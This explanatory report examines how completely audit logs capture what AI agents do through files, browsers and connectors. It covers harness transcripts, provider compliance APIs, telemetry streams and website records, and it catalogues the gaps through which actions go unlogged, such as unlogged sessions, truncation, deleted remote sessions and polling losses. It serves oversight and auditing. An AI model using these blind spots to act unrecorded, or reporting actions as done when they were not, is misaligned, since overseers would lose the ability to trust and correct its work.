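# Completeness of audit logs for AI agents that use browsers, files and plug-ins

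## What an AI agent does, and which logs could record it

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions as well as write. Given a task in ordinary language, it opens files, works through web pages and calls outside services such as a calendar or chat system, usually under the account of the person who set the task. Organisations keep audit logs of this activity, as they do of employees' computer use, to investigate incidents, settle disputes and meet legal duties. An agent can reach a file or website by several routes, and some may bypass the log entirely, so investigators would not find those actions in it.

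### From tool call to effect

The language model at the centre of an agent produces text and cannot itself open a file or click a button. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for Claude models, describes how that text leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as a file-reading tool and a path. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the outcome, called the tool result, in the next message to the model. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until something stops it.

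The software that runs this cycle is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as a synonym, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Every tool call that the harness carries out passes through the loop, so developers tend to put the logging there too. The stored sequence of prompts, replies, tool calls and results (the session transcript) is therefore normally the harness's record of its own work. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that ran the agent, and found none. This result calls for some caution because a language model read the source code, though a second model from another vendor also found no such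 record.

According to Anthropic, the customer's own code executes most tool calls, but web search, web fetching and some code execution run on Anthropic's servers, where a single request can trigger several searches before any reply arrives. The customer's harness then receives a description of what ran and what it returned. The fetch itself leaves no trace on the customer's computer or network because it happens on Anthropic's servers.

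### Three actions and the parties that can record them

Suppose an employee asks an agent on her computer to handle a contract renewal. The agent reads the contract on the company's shared drive, fills in and submits a form on the supplier's website, and then posts a summary to a team channel through a chat connector. A connector is a plug-in that lets an agent use an outside service, and many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

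At least five parties could record something about each of these actions. The table lists what each party could record in a typical set-up with its logging switched on. Logging is often switched off.

| Party | Reading the contract | Submitting the web form | Posting the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | File path and the text that came back | Clicks, typed text, often screenshots | Connector, channel, message text and the connector's reply |
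| AI provider | The same, as the harness sends it | The same, as the harness sends it | The same, as the harness sends it |
| Operating system | Which program opened which file, and when | That a browser ran and opened network connections, without the form's fields | The connector's process and connections, if it runs on this computer |
| Network gateway | Usually nothing, if the drive is inside the company network | The supplier's domain and the time; the form's contents only if the gateway decrypts web traffic | A connection to the chat service or the connector's host; nothing if outside servers make the call |
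| Receiving service | File server: account, file, time | Supplier's web server: submitted values, time, network address | Chat service: message, channel, posting account |

The harness and the provider have the fullest rows, but for the effect of an action they are closer to one source than two, because the provider's record of the effect comes from the harness. The provider holds the contract's text because the harness sent it, and if the harness reported a form as submitted when the website had rejected it, the provider would store the false report just as it would a true one. Anthropic, for example, records sessions on a user's own computer as requests reach its servers and installs nothing on the device, so its copy contains only what the client sent. The provider records only the model's requests first-hand, including any that the harness went on to ignore.

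Only the receiving service records the effect itself, but its log may be unavailable or may not show who acted. A supplier may not hand over its web server's records, and the file server and chat service may be unable to tell the agent from the employee whose login it uses. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) analyses an invented case in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The gateway's record establishes that the fourth email was sent, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

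A log entry can also contain very little. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, can stream telemetry (events that a running program sends to a collector for monitoring) to a customer's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each tool event includes the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the size of the result. By default, the events contain only metadata. An administrator can enable file paths, web addresses and other arguments, but the software cuts each string at 512 characters. Under the default setting, the log would show that a file-reading tool ran successfully, but not the name of the contract.

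### Completeness, occurrence and integrity

An organisation usually treats one of these records, its primary audit log, as official for security, legal or compliance purposes. This log might be the harness's telemetry, the provider's stored transcripts, or a central system that collects records from several places. "Every action is logged" is a claim about this log, and people tend to mix up three separate properties when they make it.

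Completeness means that every relevant action that happened is in the log. Occurrence means that every action in the log really happened. Zhao and colleagues take this pair from ISA 315, an international standard for auditors of financial statements, who have long had to worry both about invented sales and about unrecorded debts. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. The renewal task is enough to show that a log can have any one of the three while lacking the other two:

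- **Completeness alone.** The log has entries for the file read, the form and the chat post. It also has an entry for a second chat post that the chat service refused, and an administrator has since altered the time on the form's entry. Every real action is there, alongside a false one and an edited one.
- **Occurrence alone.** The log has the file read and the chat post, both real. The form never made it in, and someone later removed the message text from the chat entry. What remains describes things that happened.
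- **Integrity alone.** The harness logs the file read, logs the form as submitted although the website rejected it, and omits the chat post. Nobody touches the log afterwards. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, would verify without complaint.

A log can fail on occurrence without anyone intending to deceive. If a harness logs what the model wrote or what a web page displayed, it can record an action that never took effect. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with a statement that the flight is booked, when the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

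Dai and colleagues sort errors in a record into omissions, fabrications and rewrites. Omissions violate completeness, fabrications violate occurrence, and rewrites violate both. For example, if a software test fails but the record shows it passing, the logged event did not happen and the event that did happen is not in the log. This does not violate integrity if the harness recorded the test as passing from the start.

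Occurrence and completeness also require searches in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the primary audit log and looks for its effect in the world, such as a message in the chat channel. To test completeness, the auditor starts with a record outside that log, such as a supplier's confirmation or a server's log, and checks whether the action appears in the primary log. Reading the primary log alone, however carefully, cannot replace this second search. Reconciliation means doing both searches systematically, entry by entry.

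### Never recorded, or never read

When an investigator says that an action "isn't in the logs", it may have been recorded somewhere nobody checked, or it may never have been recorded. For example, a chat post might be missing from the primary audit log but present in the chat service's own records, which nobody at the company exported or opened. The company can still find it if someone looks before the service deletes its old records. If no party recorded a form submission, better search tools will not help. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about individual details: later analysis can sometimes infer who did something from the surviving text, but it cannot recover a field that left no trace.

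The coding harness SWE-agent can omit a model's attempted actions from its saved record. It accepts only one tool call per reply. Dai and colleagues observed that when a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves a record that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls had no outside effect, so the gap is in the record of what the model tried to do. The saved file looks complete, and the researchers noticed the gap only because their test environment kept its own copy of the messages.

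Records lost after they were made are an intermediate case. In another part of the invented email case, a server held the approvals for outgoing emails, and a storage migration destroyed an hour of them. An auditor who finds no approval for an email sent in that hour cannot conclude that nobody approved it. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping and leave the question about the email undecided. This seems right, because treating a missing approval as proof of a violation would punish people for a disk fault, while treating it as proof of good conduct would let people hide violations by losing logs.

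### Measuring how much a log covers

*Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, offers two ways to quantify these gaps. Both concern policy-relevant actions, which Nian and colleagues take to include tool calls, requests to outside systems, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-offs between agents. Each organisation has to decide its own list.

The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of policy-relevant actions about which the record holds anything at all:

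ACR = policy-relevant actions with at least one recoverable field ÷ all policy-relevant actions

Record Fidelity (RF) concerns only the actions that made it in. For each of them, take the fields that a reader would need to reconstruct the action's outward effect, find the share that the record preserves, and average those shares:

RF = average, over recorded actions, of (required fields recoverable ÷ required fields)

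An invented, longer version of the renewal task has ten policy-relevant actions. The record of each action needs four fields: the time, the account, the target (a file, web address or channel) and the content.

| Action | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the supplier's folder | All four | 4/4 |
| 2. Reads the contract | All four | 4/4 |
| 3. Reads the price annex | All four | 4/4 |
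| 4. Opens the supplier's form | Time, account, target | 3/4 |
| 5. Uploads a copy of the contract to the form | No entry | – |
| 6. Submits the form | Time, account | 2/4 |
| 7. Downloads the supplier's receipt | No entry | – |
| 8. Saves the receipt to the drive | Time, account, target | 3/4 |
| 9. Looks up the team channel | Time, account | 2/4 |
| 10. Posts the summary | Time, account | 2/4 |

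Eight of the ten actions have an entry, so ACR is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. The eight shares add up to 6, so RF is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Every action here needs the same number of fields, so the log holds 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%, of all the required information.

Neither ACR nor RF means much without the other. If the harness had also failed to log actions 6, 9 and 10, ACR would drop to 0.50 but RF would rise to 0.90, because those poorly recorded actions would no longer lower the average. Both measures also ignore the importance of each action, so the upload of a contract to an outside company, one of the two actions missing from the log, counts as much as the folder listing.

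RF also depends on which fields are required. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a much longer list than the four used here, including the instruction behind the action, the authority under which the agent acted, any policy decision and links to related steps. If each action needed eight fields and the log held the same ones as before, RF would be 0.375. A single missing field can also matter more than the average suggests. If company policy forbids posting contract summaries to channels with outside guests, nobody can tell from this log whether the agent complied, whatever the overall scores, because the entry for action 10 lacks the channel. Nian and colleagues prove the general version of this, but they say they have not measured a full set of these scores on any deployed system or worked out what score would be good enough.

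A harder problem with ACR is that an auditor who has only the log doesn't know the denominator. The table above has ten rows because whoever invented the example knew about all ten actions, but the auditor sees only eight entries. Those entries are consistent with an ACR of 1.00 if the agent took eight actions, 0.80 if it took ten, or 0.10 if it took eighty. The numerator is also provisional until someone checks that the logged actions happened, because an entry for an action that never happened should not count.

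Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that a log alone cannot establish compliance if the party under audit can omit entries. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, every action the agent took complied with policy. In the second, the agent took the same actions plus one violation, which the harness did not log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict on both, and a verdict of "compliant" would be wrong for the second. The assumption that entries can be omitted covers ordinary bugs as well as bad faith.

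Sequence numbers can reveal some missing events. The Cowork telemetry that Anthropic describes includes a counter that increases with each event in a session. If the counter always increases by one, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an event was lost after it was numbered. The counter can't reveal an action that the harness never turned into an event, because that action was never numbered.

Each unlogged action that the auditor finds lowers the maximum possible ACR. If the supplier confirms that it received an uploaded contract, and the log has no such entry, then at least nine actions took place and ACR is at most 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. To establish a minimum, the auditor needs evidence that no relevant action could be missing from both the log and the sources the auditor compared it with. A company can come close to this for external email by forcing every message through one gateway that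 the agent does not control.

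## Session logs kept by the AI provider

The AI provider's servers receive the agent's conversation, so an organisation can often get a second record from the provider to compare with its own log. Anthropic offers such records through its Compliance API, which lets a customer's compliance staff, or the software they use, request stored activity. They use it for eDiscovery (collecting electronic evidence for lawsuits and investigations) and data loss prevention (catching confidential material as it leaves the company).

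Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes the agent part of the interface and divides sessions by where they run. Local sessions run on the user's computer and include Cowork, the coding agent Claude Code, the Claude in Chrome browser extension, and add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software. Remote sessions run mostly on Anthropic's cloud servers and include Cowork tasks started from a web browser or phone, and Claude Tag, an agent that people use from Slack.

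### How requests become a transcript

During the session, the harness sends the conversation so far each time it needs another reply, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic stores these requests with Claude's replies and later joins the new material from each into one local transcript.

Every message in the transcript takes the time of the request it came from, so the transcript doesn't record exactly when a tool ran. In a short sample in the documentation, a user asks Cowork to fix a failing software test. Claude replies that it will read the test file first and outputs a tool call. The harness reads the file and sends a second request that includes the file's text, and Claude answers with a diagnosis. The user's instruction and the tool call are both timestamped 14:02:11, while the file's text and the diagnosis are both timestamped 14:02:38. The harness opened the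 file at some point in those 27 seconds, and an investigator matching the transcript to a file server's log has to allow for that.

At the end of the sample, Claude reports that it has updated the test, but the transcript has no tool call that edits a file. Anthropic probably shortened the example, but in a real case, as with the flight booking, an auditor would have to check the file itself.

Anthropic says that a local transcript covers what the user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". The transcript includes file and network activity only if it appears in a tool call or tool result. If an agent runs a script that copies forty files, the transcript has the command and whatever text the script printed, which may not include the file names. The timing of requests creates another gap. If the user closes the app just after a tool has run, the harness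 never sends the result, and the transcript ends with a tool call whose outcome nobody at Anthropic can see.

### What Anthropic removes or shortens

Even the material that does reach Anthropic's servers comes back to the customer incomplete.

| Part of a local session | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A marker in its place |
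| Claude's reasoning before a reply | Nothing |
| Tool definitions and connector settings | Nothing |
| Images and PDFs | A placeholder |
| Web search results and the output of Anthropic's code execution tool | A placeholder; the search query or the code remains |
| Source citations in an answer | The answer's text without the citations |
| Tool inputs and result texts longer than 10,000 bytes | The first 10,000 bytes, or up to about 1 MiB on request |

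In the contract renewal described earlier, how much of the contract appears in the transcript depends on how the harness passed it to the model. If the harness sent a PDF, the transcript has a placeholder. If it extracted the text first, a reviewer who keeps the default settings sees roughly the first 1,600 words. When an agent uses screenshots to work through a web form, the transcript includes its clicks and typed text but not the screenshots.

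A reviewer who sees a placeholder knows that something is missing, but the logs omit reasoning and tool definitions without leaving one. The missing tool definitions matter more for an audit, because without them a reviewer can see which tools the agent used but not which others it had. A company that wants to know whether an agent could have sent email during a session needs to keep its own record of the configuration.

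Tool inputs arrive as JSON, a structured text format, and an input cut off at the 10,000-byte limit is no longer valid JSON. Monitoring software that skips entries it can't parse would therefore skip the longest inputs. In one product, Claude Science, the cut can also fall before the connector call that a monitor is meant to detect. Setting the limit to its maximum avoids most of these problems, but the customer then has to protect the fuller transcripts, since Anthropic does not mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in them.

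### Sessions with no transcript

A larger gap concerns whole sessions. The next table gives the coverage that Anthropic described in late 2026.

| Session | Transcript available through the Compliance API? |
|---|---|
| Cowork on the user's computer | Yes |
| Cowork in Anthropic's cloud | Yes, until someone deletes the session |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, with an Enterprise login | Yes |
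| Claude Code on the user's computer, with a developer's API key | No |
| Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | No |
| Claude Code in the cloud, including scheduled routines | No |
| Claude in Chrome, Claude Science and the office add-ins | Yes, except in organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law |
| Claude Tag | Yes, until someone removes the channel or disconnects Slack |
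| Any local session under zero data retention, an agreement that Anthropic will not keep the content | No |

Claude Code on a laptop leaves a transcript when an employee signs in with the company's Enterprise account, but not when the employee enters an API key. The three "yes" and "no" rows for it can therefore describe the same person working on the same files. A company that uses these transcripts as its primary audit log has to control how people sign in. The transcripts also exclude programs that a company builds itself on Anthropic's models. For those programs, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists administrative events, such as the creation of a key, but no prompts or replies.

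Anthropic captures local sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API switched on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises companies to enable the API before employees get access, because missed sessions cannot be recovered later. The API's Activity Feed, which lists events such as logins, file uploads and changes to settings, has the same limitation. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, if an administrator turns the API off in the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, the feed still records who did so and when. An auditor can therefore date the gap but cannot find out what happened during it.

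When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic's API continues to list it with a deletion date but without its content. If the user deletes a remote session instead, the API stops listing it, and neither the customer nor the API can restore it. An employee under investigation could therefore delete a remote session without leaving a marker in the session list, and the company would still have the session only if it had already copied it. Users cannot delete Anthropic's copy of a local session, so if someone deletes a conversation in one of the office add-ins, the session stays on the list.

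Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years by default, for a shorter or longer period if the customer has set one, and for at most 30 days in organisations set up for HIPAA. The retention period runs separately for each request, so a session that continues for months loses its earliest requests first. As this happens, the session's listed start date moves later, and a reviewer who looked only at the list could mistake the oldest surviving request for the start of the work.

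### Markers for missing and unverified messages

Anthropic labels messages whose content it cannot return or whose source it cannot confirm. Three of these labels matter most to someone checking whether a log is complete.

The API gives the reason `not_captured` when no content is available for a turn in the conversation. This can mean that Anthropic never stored the content or that its data-handling policies withhold it, and a reviewer cannot tell which. If a customer's own encryption key has stopped working, the API returns a temporary error instead.

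`client_aborted` means the harness closed the connection or cancelled the request before Claude's reply was complete. The transcript then has none of the reply, including any part that had already reached the user's computer. This is usually harmless, since people often interrupt agents. But some harnesses might start on a tool call before the rest of the reply has arrived. If one then cancelled the request, the action would have taken place with no tool call in the transcript.

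`client_asserted` applies to messages that appear in the conversation history as Claude's own but match no reply that Anthropic captured. The harness supplies the history, so a harness that is faulty or built to deceive could insert words that Claude never produced. The mismatch can also be innocent, because a session already under way when capture began would presumably contain earlier replies that Anthropic had not stored.

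The check behind this last label covers only Claude's replies. In the sample session, the provenance field is blank both for Claude's replies and for the file's text, which came from the harness. Anthropic defines a blank field as marking verified content that its API captured, but for a tool result, "verified" can only mean that the text reached Anthropic's servers.

When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The transcript marks where this happened and continues with the new content. However, if the customer has set a limited retention period, Anthropic withholds the new content up to its last message attributed to Claude, presumably so that expired material doesn't survive in a summary. The reviewer then cannot see the context the model had when it continued.

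### Why "not found" is ambiguous

Suppose an investigator has the identifier of a local session and asks the API for it. The answer may be 404, the standard web code for "not found". According to Anthropic, that answer covers four situations, and the response does not distinguish between them:

- The session belongs to an organisation that the investigator's access key cannot read.
- The session does not exist.
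- The session took place under zero data retention.
- Every request in the session has passed its retention date.

In three of the four cases, the agent may well have done the work. Checking the session list does not help, because it leaves out the same sessions. The investigator can narrow the possibilities by checking which organisations the key covers, which retention rules applied and how old the session would be. If none of these explains the result, the session may never have existed, or its requests may have gone somewhere the API does not cover, such as Amazon Bedrock.

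A 404 for a remote session can mean that the session is still starting up, in which case the error clears with time. It can also mean that someone deleted the session, that it never existed, or that the key has no access to it, and waiting does not fix those cases.

### Losing sessions while copying them

Many companies copy provider records into a central security monitoring system, known as a SIEM. To do this, a program polls the API, checking for new records at regular intervals. The company can lose sessions at this step even if Anthropic captured them perfectly.

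A program that copies sessions on a schedule can miss some because there is a short delay, typically a few minutes, between a request reaching Anthropic and the session appearing in search results. Suppose the program runs every hour and searches for sessions active since its previous run. An employee has a brief session at 9:59, and it becomes searchable at 10:02. The 10:00 run misses it because it isn't searchable yet, and the 11:00 run misses it because that search only covers sessions active since 10:00. Every later run searches from a later time, so unless the employee resumes the session, the program never copies it and no error is produced.

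Anthropic warns that this loss is silent and permanent, and recommends starting each search's time range a few minutes before the previous run began, then discarding duplicates by their identifier. Periodically searching an older period catches more of the missed sessions. The loss is permanent only for the polling program, because Anthropic keeps the session until it expires and a later search of that hour will find it. In an organisation set up for HIPAA, sessions expire after 30 days.

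Other mistakes can also leave a transcript copy incomplete without anyone noticing. The API returns long transcripts in pages, and a page can end early when it reaches a size limit. A program that treats a short page as the last one will miss the rest of the session.

The Activity Feed has the same indexing problem as the session list. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* adds that the feed provides no total count and no checksum, a short value computed from the data that would reveal a missing record. It suggests that customers keep their own note of each export's start and end points, record count and run time. Such a note shows that the program processed everything the API returned, but not whether the API left out any events.

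### How Cowork came to be covered

Cowork shows why a statement about log coverage needs a date. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not include Cowork activity. Conversation history stayed on each user's computer, where administrators could neither manage nor export it. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Yet Cowork was to be on by default for Team and Enterprise customers, so a company that had not read the page could have employees using it without audit logs.

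Syracuse University explained in *Claude Cowork* that it had disabled the product for everyone in its organisation. It said the most critical reason was that audit logs and the Compliance API did not cover the product.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a beta of session records for Enterprise customers in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. By late 2026, Anthropic described the session records for Cowork, Claude Code and the Microsoft 365 add-ins as stable. Records for Claude Science, the Google add-ins and Claude in Chrome remained in beta.

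The Compliance API lists a session only if Anthropic captured at least one of its requests, so it omits Cowork sessions that ended before capture began for that customer. For work done in spring 2026, a company has only the history that remains on the user's computer and any telemetry it was collecting then. The API also requires an Enterprise plan for session content, so companies on the smaller Team plan can use Cowork but cannot retrieve its transcripts through the API.

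Anthropic's pages were sometimes inconsistent during these changes. In late 2026, its list of integrations still marked the Microsoft 365 add-ins as beta, and its FAQ listed remote coverage for Cowork only, while the main documentation also included Claude Tag. Someone who has to certify coverage would do better to run a test session in each product and check whether it appears in the logs than to rely on these pages.

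### The telemetry stream

Cowork's telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. In March, this telemetry was the only central record of Cowork that Anthropic offered, and the company said it did not replace audit logging for compliance. Anthropic has repeated this warning since transcripts became available. The telemetry and transcripts differ in both source and content.

| | Transcript from the Compliance API | Cowork's OpenTelemetry stream |
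|---|---|---|
| Origin | Requests that reach Anthropic | By default, software on the user's computer |
| Plans | Enterprise | Team and Enterprise |
| Delivery | The customer asks for it | Cowork sends events as they happen |
| Prompts and replies | Yes | Off by default |
| Tool inputs | Yes, with the size limits above | Off by default; shortened when on |
| Tool results | Text, with the size limits above | Success, size and similar details |
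| Approval of each action | No field for it | Yes |
| Folders the user connected | No separate record | Yes |
| Kept for | Six years by default for local sessions | As long as the customer chooses |

Claude Cowork's OpenTelemetry stream sends nothing until an administrator enters a collector's address. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that current versions then send only metadata unless the company installs a policy on each device. Some older versions of the desktop app send prompts, replies and tool inputs when no policy exists, so a company that relied on that content would lose it when the app updated. The policy has no effect on sessions that begin on the web or in the mobile app, or on scheduled tasks in the cloud. These send only metadata.

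The exporter normally runs on the user's computer, so that computer has to be able to reach the collector. Changes to the collector settings apply only to new sessions. The settings do not cover sessions in the desktop app's Code tab, so a company has to set up Claude Code's monitoring separately.

Anthropic notes that the event counter described earlier starts again when an idle session resumes or the app restarts, while the session's identifier stays the same. A later event can therefore repeat an earlier number. Events missing from the middle of a run still leave a gap in the numbering, but events missing from the end of a run, just before a reset, do not.

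The stream helps keep audit logs complete mainly because the customer holds it. If an employee deletes a remote session, the transcript disappears from Anthropic's API, but the company's collector keeps the events it has already received. Those events may contain only tool names and times, but they still show that a session existed. The stream also records whether a person approved each action or a setting allowed it automatically, which can matter a great deal when a company is deciding who was responsible.

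A company can compare the two records by matching the organisation and user identifiers they share. But both records depend on the harness, so neither would include an action that bypassed it.

### OpenAI's compliance logs

OpenAI's equivalent is the Compliance Logs Platform, launched on 11 December 2025 according to an update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The platform supplies files for successive periods, with one event per line. OpenAI describes the files as immutable, which concerns their integrity but doesn't establish that every event was recorded. The launch added logs of administrators' actions, user logins and the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

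OpenAI makes the records available to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. Its *Compliance API documentation* gives a retention period of 30 days, so a customer whose download program fails has a month to notice. Anthropic's six-year default gives a company much longer to find and fill gaps in its copy. OpenAI customers also fetch the files by event type and period, as a quickstart from OpenAI (2025) shows, so a program written before a new event type existed will not collect those events until someone adds the type.

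A change in 2026 could also have caused companies to lose data. OpenAI released a new log for conversations on 5 March and removed the old route to them on 5 June. Its help page names only one outside vendor that supports the new log, the eDiscovery company Relativity, although all the listed vendors can collect the other log types. A company that relied on another vendor should check whether it has received any conversations since June.

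It is harder to tell how much of an agent's activity these logs record than it is for Anthropic's. For Codex, OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, identifiers such as user and time, and token usage (the amount of text processed), but not tool calls. Companies that build on the platform describe more. Elastic, which makes log-search software, lists tool calls and plug-ins among the contents of the Codex log, and Enkrypt AI's *OpenAI Compliance API* describes coverage of tool and MCP calls across the command line, code editors and the web. These vendors read the files, so tool calls are probably there. But neither description states whether the log includes every tool call or how much of each result it keeps.

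The position is similar for workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT for their own staff. Elastic lists their runs, connector calls and access to stored memory among the events it collects. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* promises "supported logs and metadata", which leaves OpenAI to decide what it supports. In the separate ChatGPT agent, which works in a remote browser, OpenAI takes no screenshots while a user has taken control to type a password. This is sensible for privacy, but the screenshots also omit anything else the user does during that time.

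According to Enkrypt AI, these logs, like Anthropic's, do not cover software that customers build on the provider's models. OpenAI has separate audit logs for the platform on which developers build such software. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* notes that a customer must switch on these logs before any data is available, and that OpenAI keeps them on a best-effort basis with no guaranteed retention period.

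In a post on running Codex safely, OpenAI (2026) says it addresses some of these limits internally by requiring employees to sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their activity available in the compliance logs. This prevents the kind of gap that occurs in Anthropic's coverage of Claude Code when someone uses a personal API key. OpenAI also includes the text of prompts in Codex's OpenTelemetry export, along with approvals, tool results and the network connections that Codex's proxy allowed or blocked. This export is not available everywhere, because Codex tasks in the cloud send no telemetry from a device, according to *OpenAI Compliance Logs* by the software company Speakeasy.

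OpenAI's security team reads the Codex logs alongside alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors programs, files and connections on employees' computers. When an alert flags suspicious activity, the Codex logs help the team work out what the user asked for and why the agent acted as it did. OpenAI presents this as a way to understand the agent's intent. It also partly tests whether the logs are complete, because the alerts don't come from Codex and could lead the team to a file change missing from its logs.

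## Actions taken through a web browser

A tool call that reads a file usually names the file, but a browser tool call may give only a point on the screen to click, and the effect of that click depends on which page was open. The supplier's renewal form in the earlier example involves several such clicks, and no single record on the company's side is sure to contain everything the form sent.

### The path of a form submission

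The harness first gives the model either text from the page or a screenshot. It can save this input in the session transcript. The AI provider also receives a copy, although Anthropic's Compliance API replaces screenshots with placeholders. Automated safety checks on Claude's browser actions can examine the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Its guide for administrators doesn't give customers a way to retrieve that copy.

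The model replies with a command, such as a click or text to type. A click command based on a screenshot normally gives coordinates, while one based on page text may identify the button. The transcript records the command and any text the model types, but not what other software enters. For example, if a company enables the 1Password integration, 1Password fills in the password directly on the page, and Anthropic says Claude never sees it.

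The harness passes the command to the browser, which carries out the click much as if a person had made it. The browser then sends the current value of each field in the form to the supplier. The browser's history may list the page's address, but it doesn't keep the submitted values. A network gateway has them only if it decrypts web traffic.

When the supplier's server receives the request, its access log typically records the time, the network address, the requested page and a result code. The values entered in the form normally go into a separate database, so an investigator who asks the supplier for "the server logs" may receive a file without them.

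Finally, the harness sends the model a view of the new page. The transcript can't contain evidence of the outcome before this point. If the harness sends the confirmation page as a screenshot, a reviewer using Anthropic's API has only Claude's description of the page, which could be wrong.

### Why a log of clicks is not enough

Suppose the renewal form sends six values, and the agent types two of them and clicks Submit. The table traces each value.

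| Value the supplier receives | How it got into the form | Log of clicks and typing | Screenshot before the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract number | The site filled it in | Absent | Visible |
| Purchase order number | The agent typed it | Present | Visible |
| Term of 36 months | Default choice in a menu | Absent | Visible |
| Start date of 4 March 2027 | The agent typed 03/04/2027, meaning 3 April, and the page's code converted it | Typed text only | Typed text only |
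| Consent to automatic renewal | A box ticked by default, further down the page | Absent | Absent |
| Price-list version | A hidden field | Absent | Absent |

The log of clicks and typing contains only one of the six values in the form the supplier received. A screenshot adds the contract number and the 36-month term, which could easily lead to a dispute. A reviewer with both would still not learn that the company had consented to automatic renewal or that the start date had changed. The request contains all six values, and the supplier's stored copy should too.

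If a log records a click only as screen coordinates, it may be unclear which button the agent clicked. The same point may fall on Submit or Cancel, depending on the size of the window and how far the agent has scrolled. Opening the site later doesn't settle what the agent clicked or submitted, because the layout may have changed and the default field values may differ between accounts. A harness could avoid much of this uncertainty by saving the page's address, the label of the clicked button and the value of every field just before each click.

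### One click, many requests

A click on Submit can start a long chain of requests. The page's code might first check the purchase order number with the server and then send the form. The server might direct the browser to a confirmation page, which loads images, scripts and perhaps a tracking service run by another company. The model receives only a view of the final page. The transcript would record one click, while a proxy, a gateway that relays web traffic, might log forty requests to six domains.

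To check completeness, an auditor therefore has to find the request that carried the form's values and match it to the click by time and destination. The auditor can't do this by comparing the number of clicks with the number of requests.

Data can also leave the browser before anyone clicks Submit, because many forms save a draft as the user types. If an agent enters a confidential price in such a form and then abandons the task, the supplier may already have the price, even though the transcript contains no submission. A click on Submit may also send nothing because the page's code found an empty field. A log that treats the click as a submission would then record a submission that didn't happen.

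### Whose name the website records

Websites usually identify signed-in users by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each request. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome works in the user's browser with the accounts they are already signed in to. Codex can also work in Chrome when a task needs a signed-in website, and OpenAI gives the example of asking it to update an account in Salesforce, a customer database. If an employee does this, the request carries their cookie and comes from their browser and network address, so Salesforce would normally list the employee as the author of the change.

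The browser built into Anthropic's desktop app is separate and starts without the employee's logins, but employees can import cookies from another browser. Anthropic enables imports by default on Team and Enterprise plans, except in organisations set up for HIPAA. If an administrator later turns imports off, cookies already imported remain until they expire or the user clears them. The Compliance API records changes to this setting, but the ordinary audit log export has no separate event for them.

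An agent whose browser runs on a provider's servers has a different network address from the employee, but the address may not be enough to identify the agent. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that cloud addresses have several layers of ownership and that an agent may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. Where a website allows it, giving the agent its own account is simpler, because the site's existing logs then separate the agent's actions from the employee's.

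Sometimes the agent and the employee each do part of an action. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, and may hand the task back to the user to accept terms of service or complete a payment. In the renewal example, the agent might fill in the form and the employee click Submit. The supplier would correctly record that the employee submitted it, but the employee may never have looked at the 36-month term. An investigator therefore needs a record of who entered each value as well as who approved the submission.

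### Signed requests from agents

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for agents to identify themselves to websites. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, and Major works at Google. Their text of September 2026 is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The method has three steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
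2. The agent signs chosen parts of each request. It sends the signature with a list of the parts it covers, the times when it starts and expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests.

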